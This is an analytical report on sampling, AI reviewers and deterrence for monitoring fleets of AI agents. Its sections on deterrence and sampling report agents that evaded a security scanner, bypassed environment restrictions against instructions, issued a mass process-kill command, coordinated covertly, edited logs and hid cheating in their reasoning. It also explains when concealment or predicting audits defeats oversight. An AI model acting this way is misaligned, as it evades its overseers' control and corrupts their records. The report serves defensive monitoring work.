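The random share nearly doubles the number of records the next layer has to read, but a much smaller share would be of little use. If the operator sent on only 0.1% of the unflagged records, or about 9,500 of them, it would find two bad ones on average and might easily find none.

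The estimate also depends on the accuracy of the later layers. If they recognise only half of the bad records in the random share, the operator will estimate that the first reviewer missed 1,000 and put its detection rate at 89% instead of 80%. False alarms are an even bigger problem. If the second reviewer wrongly flags just 1% of the harmless records in the random share, there will be about 4,700 false alarms alongside the 100 real cases. People have to check the flagged records before the operator multiplies the number of confirmed cases by 20.

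OpenAI tests its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic. Tests on recorded incidents show whether the monitors would catch a known fault again. To find out what the monitors are missing now, someone has to look at current traffic they did not flag.

### Can AI reviewers measure how common misconduct is?

Hall and Thompson think the reviewers they tested are not good enough when an operator must catch nearly every case, but are "extremely useful" for estimating how common bad behaviour is. Developers want such estimates. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment as one of its three approaches, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits.

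The raw share of flagged records is a very poor estimate when misconduct is rare. In the example, the reviewer flags 5.075% of the records, about 50 times the true rate of 0.1%. But an operator who knows the reviewer's error rates can correct for them. If a share *p* of records are bad, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-positive rate, the flag rate is

*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Rearranging this gives

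*p* = (flag rate − *f*)/(*d* − *f*).

For the example, the result is (5.075% − 5%)/(80% − 5%) = 0.1%, which is correct.

Because 5.075% and 5% are so close, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate changes the estimate greatly. If the operator assumes 4.9% instead of 5%, the formula gives (5.075% − 4.9%)/(80% − 4.9%), or about 0.23%, more than twice the true rate. If the operator assumes 5.1%, the result is negative.

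| True share of bad records | Flag rate | Estimate if *f* is taken as 4.9% | Estimate if *f* is taken as 5.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.075% | 0.23% | −0.03% |
| 1% | 5.75% | 1.13% | 0.87% |
| 5% | 8.75% | 5.13% | 4.87% |
| 20% | 20% | 20.1% | 19.9% |

The error is never much more than 0.13 percentage points. This hardly matters if 20% of the records are bad, but it makes the estimate useless if only 0.1% are. Hall and Thompson's claim therefore holds only when misconduct is common, at least with a false-positive rate of 5%.

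Operators are unlikely to know the false-positive rate to within 0.1 points. To measure it, people have to confirm that a set of records is harmless and then count how many the AI reviewer flags. With 1,000 such records, the margin of error on a rate of 5% is 1.35 points. The true share of bad records in the example could then be anything from zero to almost 1.9%. To estimate a true share of 0.1% to within 0.02 points, the operator would need about 8 million records that people had confirmed were harmless. People could get the same precision without the AI reviewer by reading a random sample of about 96,000 records.

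Even a perfect measurement of the reviewer's error rates goes out of date. Suppose the operator gives its agents a new tool for deleting old files. The tool appears in 2% of records, and the reviewer wrongly flags half of those. These false alarms have a common cause, as failures can, and they raise the false-positive rate by about 0.9 points. An operator who still uses the old rate will conclude that misconduct has risen from 0.1% to 1.3%, although the agents are behaving as well as before.

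The detection rate matters less when misconduct is rare, but a change in it can still distort the estimate. If the agents switch to a kind of misconduct that the reviewer catches only 40% of the time, the formula will give about half the true rate, and an operator could mistake this low estimate for an improvement.

A better method uses the flags and the random share together. In the example, people confirm 8,000 bad records among the flags and estimate another 2,000 among the unflagged records. The total of 10,000 gives the correct rate of 0.1%, with an interval of about 0.096% to 0.104%. Nobody has to know the first reviewer's error rates in advance, but the method needs correct final verdicts on nearly a million records, so it is practical only if the later layers can safely dismiss most of them without a person.

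### Reviewers that share the agents' model

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) points out that a developer's AI reviewers often run on the developer's own models. It treats trust in the monitors as a separate claim that outside evaluators should test, along with whether the monitors cover every agent and can detect misconduct. METR's investigators had this problem when they used copies of one of the attacking models.

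A reviewer can favour agents like itself without being deceptive. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges give higher scores to models more similar to themselves. Scoring answers is different from searching transcripts for misconduct, but a reviewer is likely to approve a mistake that it would have made itself.

Ghanem and Al-Bander give a formula for the cost of shared mistakes. Let *a* be the chance that an agent misses a fault in its own work, *b* the chance that the reviewer misses it, and ρ the correlation between the two. The chance that both miss it is

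*ab* + ρ√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

Suppose the agent misses 10% of faults and the reviewer misses 20%. If their misses are independent, 2% of faults get past both. If the correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0.5, then 2% + 0.5 × 12% = 8% do. The reviewer then misses 80% of the faults that the agent missed, which are the ones it was there to catch. A test on a general collection of faults would not reveal this, because the reviewer catches 80% of faults overall.

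Adding reviewers from the same model family soon stops helping, for the same reason that effective sample size has a limit. Suppose that the agent and all reviewers from its family share a blind spot that makes them miss 10% of faults, and that each independently misses 20% of the rest. With one reviewer, 13.6% of faults get past both it and the agent. With ten reviewers, 10% still get through. A single unrelated reviewer in place of the ten would reduce this to 7.8%, even if it missed 28% of faults overall, as each of the others does. This is a best case, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes too.

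Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit of an agent, using a human team, a second AI agent and the provider's logs, would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. This figure depends heavily on their assumptions that common causes account for 90% of the misses and that the internal team has a 60% chance of reporting a fault. Multiplying 60% by the remaining 10% gives 6%, so these two assumptions seem to explain nearly all of the result. If common causes accounted for only half of the misses, the same rough calculation would give 30%.

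Ghanem and Al-Bander's broader argument doesn't depend on these numbers. They give an audit separate grades from 0 to 3 for who controls the auditor, how much technology it shares with the agents and who could have altered the evidence, and the lowest grade counts for the whole audit. An unrelated reviewer is therefore of limited use if the agents can edit the logs it reads, as some did in July. An unaltered log can also mislead if it is incomplete. They cite a provider that recorded the contents of web pages and found that 74 of its readings had stopped exactly at its software's size limit. An AI reviewer that reads only the beginning of a very long transcript has the same problem, so they recommend that every important record state what it covers and what it leaves out.

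Wang found that using another company's model as the reviewer, the obvious remedy, can work worse than having agents review their own plans. Attacks succeeded 4.5% of the time when agents reviewed their own plans and 10.3% of the time when a model from another company did. Wang attributes this to blind spots that models share because their developers train them for safety in similar ways.

The detailed results suggest a simpler explanation. GPT-5.5 was probably just the better reviewer in this test, whichever model's plans it was reading. The experiment had 338 runs, divided among three agents and four defences, or about 28 for each combination. All of the successful attacks under outside review were against GPT-5.5, which Wang had paired with Claude Opus 4.7 as the reviewer. A third of the attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded under that review, and none did when it reviewed itself. When Claude Opus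 was the agent, 14.8% of attacks succeeded when it reviewed itself, and none did when GPT-5.5 reviewed it.

An operator therefore can't choose a reviewer by its developer alone. Size is no guide either. Of the ten openly available models Wang also tested as reviewers, the largest did worst and one of the smallest was among the most reliable.

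## Does the chance of being reviewed deter an AI agent?

Economists have worked out when the prospect of review deters people from misconduct. Their argument applies only partly to AI agents, which have no money or career to lose and can sometimes alter the evidence.

### Becker's argument

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to get more from it than from spending their time and money in some other way. For someone indifferent to risk, an offence does not pay when

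chance of detection × sanction > gain.

Suppose a broker would gain 10 by breaking a rule and would lose 1,000 if caught. Breaking the rule stops paying once the chance of detection exceeds 10/1,000, or 1%. With a sanction of only 100, the chance would have to exceed 10%. Heavy sanctions can therefore replace frequent review, and they cost less, because a firm has to pay its reviewers whether or not they find anything. If the reviewers recognise only half of the violations they read, the firm must review more than 2% of the work to push the chance of detection above 1%.

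Becker also saw problems with rare, severe punishment. Juries may refuse to convict if the penalty seems excessive. American data on seven serious crimes also suggested that offenders responded more to a change in the chance of conviction than to an equal percentage change in the punishment. In Becker's theory, this means offenders like taking risks, so rare, heavy penalties deter them less than frequent, light ones with the same average punishment.

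The argument applies fairly well to brokers. A broker can lose money, a licence and a career, and these losses may far outweigh the gain from one improper trade. Brokers can also learn about the sanctions by reading the rules or watching what happens to a colleague. In practice the sanctions are weaker than they sound, since many offenders who leave their firms soon find another job in the industry.

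### What can an agent lose?

Shutting an agent down is a sanction only if the agent tends to avoid being shut down, and few operators would want to train that tendency into it. The closest equivalent to a fine is a penalty in training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries various behaviours, and the training process adjusts its weights so that it repeats the ones that earn a high reward. If the developer lowers the reward whenever a reviewer detects misconduct, the penalty affects how every later copy of the model behaves.

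Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, distinguishes penalties in training from fixes such as output filters, which leave the weights unchanged. Review in deployment also leaves the weights unchanged by itself. A reviewer who flags a bad action may stop that agent, but the other copies will behave as they did before unless the developer retrains the model or the agents anticipate being reviewed.

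When agents do anticipate review, deterrence depends on the chance they expect, as *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) points out for hidden inspections. If an operator reviews 2% of actions but the agent acts as though the figure were 0.5%, the expected sanction in the example is 5 instead of 20, so a gain of 10 still exceeds it. Uncertainty can also help the operator. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* analyses an agent that cannot tell whether a task is real or a test, and this uncertainty could lead a misaligned agent to behave well in both.

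A rare penalty may also be hard to learn from. If the developer penalises 1% of violations, there is a 37% chance that 100 violations in a row will go unpunished, in which case training will have rewarded them all. Setting a penalty of 1,000 in training also doesn't guarantee that the model will act as though it had 1,000 to lose. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) describes AI behaviour as a by-product of training, not something developers explicitly design.

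Some evidence suggests that penalties work when developers apply them throughout training. Hochberg reanalysed published results for coding models that researchers rewarded for passing one visible test while holding back others. The researchers based the penalty on a probe that looked for signs of deception in the model's activations. Without a penalty, 21 of 29 training runs produced a model whose pass rate on the visible test was more than 30 percentage points above its pass rate on all the tests. With the heaviest penalty, 13 of 90 did. But in another experiment that Hochberg describes, researchers penalised a model whenever a second model caught it cheating. After prolonged training, the first model still cheated, but its written reasoning no longer revealed its intention.

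Some developers don't penalise everything they detect. According to Hochberg, OpenAI leaves the rewards unchanged for training samples that its misalignment monitors flag, because a penalty might teach the model to hide misconduct. The monitors can still find misconduct, but they don't deter it through training.

### One model, one response to review

Copies of a model share any response to review that the model has learned. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez had three models set prices in a simulated market with two sellers. Claude Sonnet 4 moved to the competitive price when an overseer could veto its choices. DeepSeek-Chat V3 responded most to a request to revise its price, and GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above the competitive level under every kind of oversight. An operator that switches models may therefore need to test again whether its reviews deter the agents.

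An error in setting the review rate does more harm when agents all respond to the rate in the same way. Suppose 1,000 brokers would gain amounts spread evenly between 5 and 15 from a violation, and the sanction is 1,000. A detection chance of 0.9% deters 400 of them and a chance of 1.1% deters 600, so a rate that is slightly too low does limited damage. If 1,000 copies of one model could each gain 10 from a violation, a chance of 0.9% deters none of them and 1.1% deters all. Real copies choose partly at random, so the change would be less abrupt. But they can also share a mistaken belief about review, as hundreds of agents did in July 2026.

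### When agents can conceal what they did

Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, extend Becker's argument to agents that can tamper with the evidence. In their model, an agent chooses between an authorised action and a violation, and also decides how much effort to spend on concealing the violation. The developer commits in advance to a random method of choosing how to evaluate the agent, and sets the sanctions. Rare audits deter every type of agent in the model under three conditions:

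- Evidence of the violation survives attempts to conceal it.
- The agent cannot learn before it acts whether an audit will follow.
- The developer can make the sanction as large as necessary, and is not limited to withholding the reward for the task.

The size of the sanction matters most when a task has no legitimate solution. If stopping earns nothing, and an agent caught cheating only loses the reward, then cheating with no other downside is better than stopping unless detection is certain. Hochberg's model gives a similar result when cheating has a small downside of its own. If cheating sets the agent back by 5% of the reward and concealing it by another 5%, withholding the reward deters concealed cheating on an impossible task only if the monitor catches more than 90% of it.

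Larger sanctions allow audits to be less frequent, but audits must be more frequent if agents can conceal violations. In the earlier example, the agent gains 10 from a violation and faces a sanction of 1,000. Suppose it can also spend 4 on concealment, which reduces the chance that an audit finds the evidence from 100% to 20%.

| Share of actions audited | Expected payoff from an open violation | Expected payoff from a concealed violation | Agent's best choice | Chance of catching the violation |
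|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 5.2 | Violate openly | 0.4% |
| 0.6% | 4 | 4.8 | Violate and conceal | 0.12% |
| 2% | −10 | 2 | Violate and conceal | 0.4% |
| 4% | −30 | −2 | Comply | – |

When the audit rate rises from 0.4% to 0.6%, the number caught per 100,000 violations falls from 400 to 120. An operator watching only that number might think that misconduct had fallen by 70%, although this agent violates as often as before. The extra audits would still deter an agent that stood to gain only 5. But they give agents that continue to violate more reason to hide their violations, and Gans and Holden show that this can lower the chance of catching them.

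To deter the agent that gains 10, the audit rate must exceed (10 − 4)/(0.2 × 1,000), or 3%. A sanction ten times as large would reduce this to 0.3%. If the agent could instead erase all the evidence at a loss of 8, it would still gain 2, whatever the sanction and however many audits the operator carried out. The operator would have to protect the records, increase the loss from erasing them or reduce the gain from violating. For example, a credit of 3 for stopping would cut the agent's advantage from violating to 7, less than the loss from erasing the evidence.

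Credit for stopping gives the agent an incentive to give up on tasks it could have completed, so someone has to check a sample of its reports. The timing of the credit may also matter. In Hochberg's simulations of a small network, introducing the credit together with the penalty often failed to replace concealed cheating with honest reports. Rewarding reports from the start of training solved this in nearly all runs.

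Heavy sanctions also make false alarms more damaging. If a reviewer wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions and catches only 5% of concealed violations, a larger fine penalises both equally and gives the agent no reason to avoid violations. In Hochberg's model, a fine can remove concealed cheating only if the monitor flags it more often than honest work. Having people check each flag before any sanction would help, but they may not keep up with the number of flags. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models the regulation of firms and finds that partial investment in AI monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence, particularly when human review is scarce.

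### Audits that an agent can predict

Suppose the agent can pay 2 to find out whether an audit will follow. It then violates only when there will be no audit, so the sanction never applies. If the operator audits a share *a* of actions, the agent's expected payoff is

(1 − *a*) × 10 − 2.

This is positive until *a* reaches 80%. A sanction of a million would not lower that figure, because the sanction does not appear in the formula. If the agent had to give up 9 to find out, the minimum would be 10%, and if it had to give up more than 10, it would have no reason to try. Gans and Holden prove in general that predictable audits have a minimum frequency that heavier sanctions cannot reduce. Rare audits with severe sanctions are therefore the most vulnerable to an agent that investigates how the selection works. Choosing what to audit after the agent has acted leaves the agent nothing to find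 out in advance.

Gans and Holden attribute the July 2026 incident to a small sanction and a scoring method that was fixed in advance. The agents expected disqualification if the scoring system caught them, so they could lose no more than the credit for the task. Those that thought they had already been disqualified had nothing further to lose. Fixing the scoring method in advance also gave the agents a reason to investigate it. Most of the evidence, by contrast, survived. Some agents disguised their commands, but according to Hochberg, OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had altered the logs its graders and monitors use.

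This explanation fits the agents' recorded reasons well, but Gans and Holden devised it after the event. Incentives also can't explain why some agents that found the message board refused to join in. Nordqvist (2026) notes in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* that the theory makes predictions about deterrence but does not measure it in a new experiment.

### Where the audits fall

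AI agents may fail to learn good behaviour even when audits make it the most rewarding choice. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) studied teams of simulated agents that shared a reward for completed tasks. Several agents witnessed each task, and any one of them could stop it by reporting it as unsafe. The whole team then lost its reward for that task, so the agents first learned to stay silent. The researchers then introduced random audits that fined agents for failing to report unsafe tasks they had witnessed.

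Suppose that each task has four witnesses, completing all the tasks earns 1, and the expected fines for never reporting total 1.5. Never reporting then earns 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and always reporting earns 0, so always reporting is better. But if the agents share one policy and each independently reports 1% of the time, a task is completed only when all four witnesses stay silent, which happens 0.99⁴ = 96.1% of the time. The reward from tasks falls to 0.961 while the fines fall only to 1.485, for a total of −0.524. This is worse than never reporting, so training pushes the agents back towards silence. They would need to report more than about 28% of the time before further training made them report more.

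Casheekar and Tangirala's solution was to concentrate audits on one group of agents, enough that the group would learn to report no matter what the others did. Its reports would stop some unsafe tasks, which removed part of the other agents' reward for silence, so fewer audits could change their behaviour. In one set of games, this approach left at least 40 of the 64 agents without audits.

In a later set of 24 games with the same audit budget throughout, teams still completed 57% of unsafe tasks under the concentrated audits. They completed 99.98% when the audits were spread evenly, and 99.6% under a rival plan that maximised the fines any group of silent agents could expect relative to the reward from its tasks. The allocation mattered less with four times the budget, when the difference between the concentrated audits and the rival plan shrank to about one percentage point, which could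 have been chance.

Shared behaviour could also help. Teams avoided getting stuck at a low level of reporting when a single random choice determined whether all their agents reported or all stayed silent. In all 48 such runs, the teams learned to stop more than 99% of unsafe tasks while completing at least 90% of legitimate ones. None of the 48 runs with independent choices and the same budget achieved this.

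Casheekar and Tangirala tested very small neural networks playing a simplified game, not deployed AI agents. The auditor knew which situations were unsafe, and every task in a situation was either unsafe or legitimate. A report stopped all of the reporter's tasks at once. Even the concentrated audits met the same standard in only 22 of 192 runs at the original budget, so the experiment doesn't show how many audits a real fleet would need.

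## How should a sample be drawn from a fleet of agents?

A reviewer with limited time can find many more failures by choosing records according to what the agents share and how risky their work looks. The operator can still get a sound estimate of the failure rate from such a sample, as long as every record had a known, nonzero chance of selection.

### Actions, runs and exchanges

The operator first has to decide what counts as one record. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for very long periods, which the company was using internally. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its environment, then posted the results there. In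 another task, after a security scanner blocked the model, it took several steps to disguise what the scanner was looking for. Each step could look acceptable on its own, although nobody would have approved the outcome.

OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged all the misses to be low-severity. One miss was a command to end every program the model had permission to end on a machine. It did no damage because it timed out. The replay is weak evidence about new kinds of misconduct, since OpenAI designed the safeguards using similar incidents.

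Suppose a reviewer can recognise misconduct only by seeing two particular actions from the same run. Drawing 5% of all actions at random gives a 0.05², or 0.25%, chance of including both. Drawing 5% of the runs and reading each one in full raises the chance to 5%, for about the same amount of reading. A reviewer looking for misconduct should therefore usually read whole runs, including the ends, since OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. An operator who wants to estimate the failure rate of single actions should still spread the reading over many runs, because actions in one run tend to fail together.

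Sometimes even a whole run is too small a unit, as when OpenAI's agents collaborated before the July attack. A reviewer can then draw one run and also read the runs of every agent it exchanged messages with. A 1% sample of runs has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39% chance of including at least one run from an exchange among 50 agents. This helps reviewers find large exchanges, but anyone estimating how common exchanges are has to correct for the larger ones being more likely to be sampled. The operator also has to know where agents can leave messages, which in July was a service for installing software.

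### Sampling across possible causes

In stratified sampling, the reviewer divides the list into groups and draws from each one. For a fleet, the useful groups are records that could fail for the same reason, such as those that share a model version, instructions, a tool, a task type or a time period. Model version is an obvious choice, since OpenAI found that one version of its models had introduced a failure mode of its own.

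Suppose an operator runs ten configurations, each with its own instructions and tools, and 5% of actions fail in one of them. A reviewer who reads 1,000 actions from a single configuration has a 10% chance of picking the faulty one, whereas a reviewer who reads 100 from each has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of seeing the fault.

Spreading the sample across configurations also helps predict how a new one will behave. If two actions from the same configuration have an intraclass correlation of 0.05, 1,000 actions from one configuration provide about as much information for this purpose as 20 independent ones. A hundred provide as much as nearly 17, so 100 from each of ten configurations provide as much as about 168. The real figure is probably lower, because the ten configurations may run on one model and so are not independent of each other.

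A simple random sample would also cover the ten configurations roughly evenly if they were equally busy. But if the faulty one produces only 0.5% of all actions, a simple random sample of 1,000 actions has about a 22% chance of including at least one of its failures. Reading 100 actions from that configuration still gives a 99.4% chance of finding one.

Spreading a sample evenly over time also makes it more likely to catch a brief fault. If a fault disables every agent from 10:05 to 10:06, a simple random sample of 1,440 actions from that day has a 63% chance of including a failure. A sample of one random action from each of the day's 1,440 minutes is certain to include one.

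When a reviewer samples equally from groups of unequal size, a plain average of the groups' failure rates can misstate the overall rate. If 1% of actions fail in a configuration that does 99.5% of the work and 20% fail in one that does the rest, the plain average is 10.5%. Weighting each rate by the configuration's share of the work gives the correct figure, about 1.1%.

Three versions, four sets of instructions, ten tools and 20 task types make 2,400 combinations, too many to draw 100 records from each. A sample of 1,000 can include about 50 records for every task type and 250 for every set of instructions, because each record counts towards both. But it may miss a fault that appears only in one combination, such as a new version using the Danish tax tool.

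Comparing groups of agents is risky if an AI reviewer supplies all the verdicts. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied AI models that label online comments for toxicity. Among comments that human raters considered harmless, Claude Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that addressed the reader at least four times. Replies deeper in a conversation address people more often, so toxicity seemed to rise with depth in Haiku's labels, although it fell slightly in the human labels. In the same way, an AI reviewer that was too quick to flag the word "delete" would make agents that manage files look worse than other agents. In Yue and Vance's simulated audits, 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out the false trend.

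### Reading risky records more often

Suppose a fleet takes 1,000,000 actions in a day, and a risk score marks 10,000 of them as risky. Of those 10,000, 2,000 are bad, and so are 500 of the other 990,000. The computer draws 20% of the risky actions and 0.1% of the rest, so the reviewer reads 2,000 + 990 = 2,990 actions.

The reviewer finds about 400 bad actions. A simple random sample of the same size would contain seven or eight. But 400 out of 2,990 is 13%, while the true rate is 0.25%. Horvitz and Thompson published the standard correction in 1952. If πᵢ is the probability that the computer selects action *i*, the estimated number of bad actions is

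the sum of 1/πᵢ over the bad actions in the sample.

Each bad action from the risky group therefore counts as 1/0.2 = 5, and each from the ordinary group counts as 1/0.001 = 1,000. The estimate is right on average because a bad action with probability πᵢ of being sampled adds 1/πᵢ when it is sampled and nothing otherwise, which averages to 1. This holds even if the failures are correlated. Angell and colleagues used the same kind of correction when they drew replies from a deliberately unsafe model.

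Any single estimate can still be some way off the true number of 2,500. The 400 bad actions from the risky group give 400 × 5 = 2,000. The ordinary group contributes half a bad action on average, so usually none or one. The estimate is therefore usually 2,000 or 3,000, and occasionally 4,000 or more.

The table compares three ways to choose 2,990 actions.

| Share of risky actions read | Share of ordinary actions read | Bad actions found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
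|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.3% | 7.5 | 912 |
| 5% | 0.25% | 101 | 478 |
| 20% | 0.1% | 400 | 711 |

The 20% design finds the most bad actions, but the 5% design estimates the total more precisely, because most of the uncertainty comes from the ordinary group. An operator should decide whether finding bad actions or estimating their number matters more before setting the rates.

Reading 990 ordinary actions turns up almost no bad ones, but it lets the reviewer detect faults that the risk score misses. If the reviewer stopped reading them, the estimate would always be close to 2,000 and its standard error would fall to 80. It would look far more reliable but would leave out 500 bad actions every time. If a new fault then produced 50,000 bad actions that the risk score classified as ordinary, the estimate would still be about 2,000. By sampling ordinary actions at the 0.1% rate, the reviewer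 would find about 50 of them on the first day.

Yue and Vance's auditing method, Threadsafe, protects against this by reserving a share δ of the sample for a uniform random draw. The variance is then at most about 1/δ times that of a fully uniform sample, however bad the risk score is. In the example, an ordinary action is about a third as likely to be drawn as it would be in a uniform sample, so a useless score would roughly triple the variance. Yue and Vance also prove that the estimates remain unbiased even if the AI labeller tries to mislead the audit. The proof assumes that the human labels are correct, so it does not cover agents that alter the records.

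Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has used such sampling every day for over a year at Pinterest, a site for sharing images. It estimates what share of views go to content that breaks a policy. The weight that determines an item's chance of selection is

*C*^ν × (*s*^γ + ε),

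where *C* is the number of views, *s* is a risk score, and ν and γ control how much each matters. The small positive number ε keeps an item selectable even if its score is close to zero. New items without a score can get the day's median score, so that they stay in the frame. In three policy areas, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples of the same size based on views alone. For a fleet of agents, *C* could be the amount of money that an action moves.

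Dobi and colleagues also report an effective sample size. If each record has a weight *a*, it is

(sum of *a*)²/(sum of *a*²).

For the 2,990 actions in the example, this is about 1,010. A reviewer who used them to study something unrelated to the risk score, such as spelling mistakes, would learn about as much as from 1,010 actions drawn uniformly. Pinterest found that daily fluctuations in many policy areas came more from labelling decisions and changes in the mix of topics than from sampling error. A larger sample would reduce only the sampling error.

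A risk score can draw on many signals. OpenAI has AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, then consider whether ChatGPT did anything that might have caused it. OpenAI's LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to identify the most useful data for evaluating safety. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and a logistic classifier can turn that list into a probability with little compute. The word "recursively" suggests that each round's results guide the next. A search guided by its earlier results tends to find more of what it has already found, so reviewers also need a uniform random sample.

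### Keeping a running total

Reviewers find failures a few at a time, so the operator needs a rule for deciding when there have been too many. One option is a running total called a CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Suppose reviewers read 200 random runs a week and normally find two failures. Each week, the operator adds the number of failures found to the total, then subtracts three, resetting the total to zero if it falls below zero. The operator investigates if the total reaches five.

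| Week | Failures found | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 |

The total reaches five in week 6, although no single week is alarming. If failures are independent and the rate stays at 1%, this rule produces a false alarm about once every 190 weeks. If the rate doubles, the total takes about five weeks on average to reach the threshold. Reacting instead to any week with seven or more failures would produce about as few false alarms, but it would take about nine weeks to detect the doubling.

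The operator can keep separate totals for each version or tool, but this produces more false alarms. Twenty totals with the same false-alarm rate would together produce a false alarm about every ten weeks, and more often if failures cluster. Pinterest's system, which compares weekly averages, has a similar problem. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, it can typically detect a relative change of 5% to 6.5%. Dobi and colleagues treat their formula as a best case because results from successive days are correlated, so they check it against past data.

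### After an update or a discovery

An update calls for extra sampling, because earlier results are only weak evidence about the new version. Counting this extra sample by task type makes more sense than setting it by date. If reviewers read the first 30 runs of each type under the new version, then for any given type they have a 96% chance of seeing a fault that spoils one run in ten. This rule also covers a type of task that first arrives a month after the update, when a reviewer following a calendar might have returned to normal sampling.

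The operator needs something to compare the new results with. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes OpenAI's method of forecasting a new model's failure rate by running the model on past conversations. Such a forecast could set the expected rate in the running total, but a poor one would cause false alarms or hide a real increase.

Once reviewers find a shared fault, the operator should check all the affected records, not just a sample. Checking the 10,000 invoices with the wrong Danish tax rate would take one person 50 working days at 200 a day, so it would be better to have a program recalculate the tax and leave only the unclear cases to people. The reviewer should also test whether the fault affects other records. If 300 random Swedish invoices contain no error, the error rate among Swedish invoices is probably below 1%.

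Failures found this way should not count toward the estimate of the overall failure rate. The reviewer searched for them because of an earlier find, so their chance of being selected was not fixed in advance, and including them would make failures look more common than they are.

### Running several different models

An operator can also limit how many agents fail together by running the fleet on more than one model. Suppose each model has a 1% chance per month of receiving an update that disables every agent using it. With one model, a fleet of 5,000 agents has a 1% chance of losing all of them. With five models from separate developers and 1,000 agents on each, the chance of losing at least 1,000 agents rises to about 4.9%, but the fleet will almost never lose all 5,000 at once. The average loss is 50 agents a month in both cases. Five models are better if the operator can cope with losing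 a fifth of the fleet but not all of it.

Mixing models helps much less with inputs that are hard for all of them. In a large fleet split equally among five models, two randomly chosen agents share a model about a fifth of the time. With the correlations from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, 0.68 within a model and 0.40 between models, their average correlation is 0.2 × 0.68 + 0.8 × 0.40, or about 0.46. If all the agents faced the same question, the standard deviation of the number that got it wrong would be only about 18% lower than with one model. Giving every agent a different model would reduce it by only 23%. These correlations come from forecasting questions, so they are a rough guide to how agents would behave.

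Mixing models does not prevent failures caused by a mistake in their shared instructions. It also adds testing and review work, because an operator with five models has to read five times as many records to know each model's failure rate as precisely as before. Adding a less reliable model raises the average failure rate. If a fifth of the work moves from a model that fails 1% of the time to one that fails 2% of the time, the overall rate rises to 1.2%.

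Running perhaps a tenth of the work on a second model may be a sensible compromise for many operators. It gives them a tested replacement if the main model fails. It also helps them diagnose problems, since a rise in failures on only one model suggests a fault in that model, while a rise on both suggests a cause they share.

### A plan for 5,000 agents and ten reviewers

Suppose each of 5,000 agents completes five runs of 40 actions in an eight-hour working day. The fleet then completes 25,000 runs, or 1,000,000 actions. A person who takes about 40 minutes to read a run can read ten a day, with time left for breaks and notes. Ten reviewers can therefore read 100 runs, or 0.4% of the total.

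AI reviewers read all 25,000 runs. Assume that they catch 80% of the bad runs they are able to recognise and, after a second automated check, wrongly flag 1% of the harmless ones. That produces about 250 false alarms a day, more than the ten people could read even if they did nothing else. The operator could divide the work like this:

| Reviewers | What they read each day | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
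| 4 | 40 runs drawn at random from the whole fleet, spread over the day | Estimate the failure rate and find what the AI reviewers miss |
| 3 | 30 runs drawn at random from those the AI reviewers flagged | Find rare failures |
| 2 | 20 runs from new versions, new tools and rare task types | Find faults in whatever has changed |
| 1 | 100 entries from services that the agents share | Find exchanges between agents and trace shared causes |

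The next table shows how many working days it would take to have a 95% chance of reading at least one failure of a given kind. The third column is based only on the 40 random runs, and the last only on the 30 flagged ones.

| Share of runs with the failure | Failures per day | Days if the AI reviewers can't recognise it | Days if they catch 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1,250 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 250 | 8 | 1 |
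| 1 in 1,000 | 25 | 75 | 2 |
| 1 in 25,000 | 1 | 1,870 | 30 |

The result depends heavily on the AI reviewers' accuracy. If they wrongly flagged 5% of harmless runs instead of 1%, the 30 days in the last row would become about 155. If people recognised only half of the failures they read, every long wait in the table would roughly double.

Over 20 working days, the four reviewers assigned to random runs would read 800 of them. If 1% of runs fail, they could estimate the failure rate with a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points. They read 200 runs a week, so the running total described above would take about five weeks on average to detect that the rate had doubled.

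New versions should go to 50 agents first. These agents complete 250 runs a day, and two reviewers can read 20 of those runs. If an update spoils one run in ten, the reviewers have an 88% chance of seeing a failure on the first day and a 99% chance by the end of the second. The 40 random runs would have only a 4% chance of including a spoiled run on the first day. If messages between agents made up 3% of the entries, the reviewer of shared services would have a 95% chance of finding one in a day.

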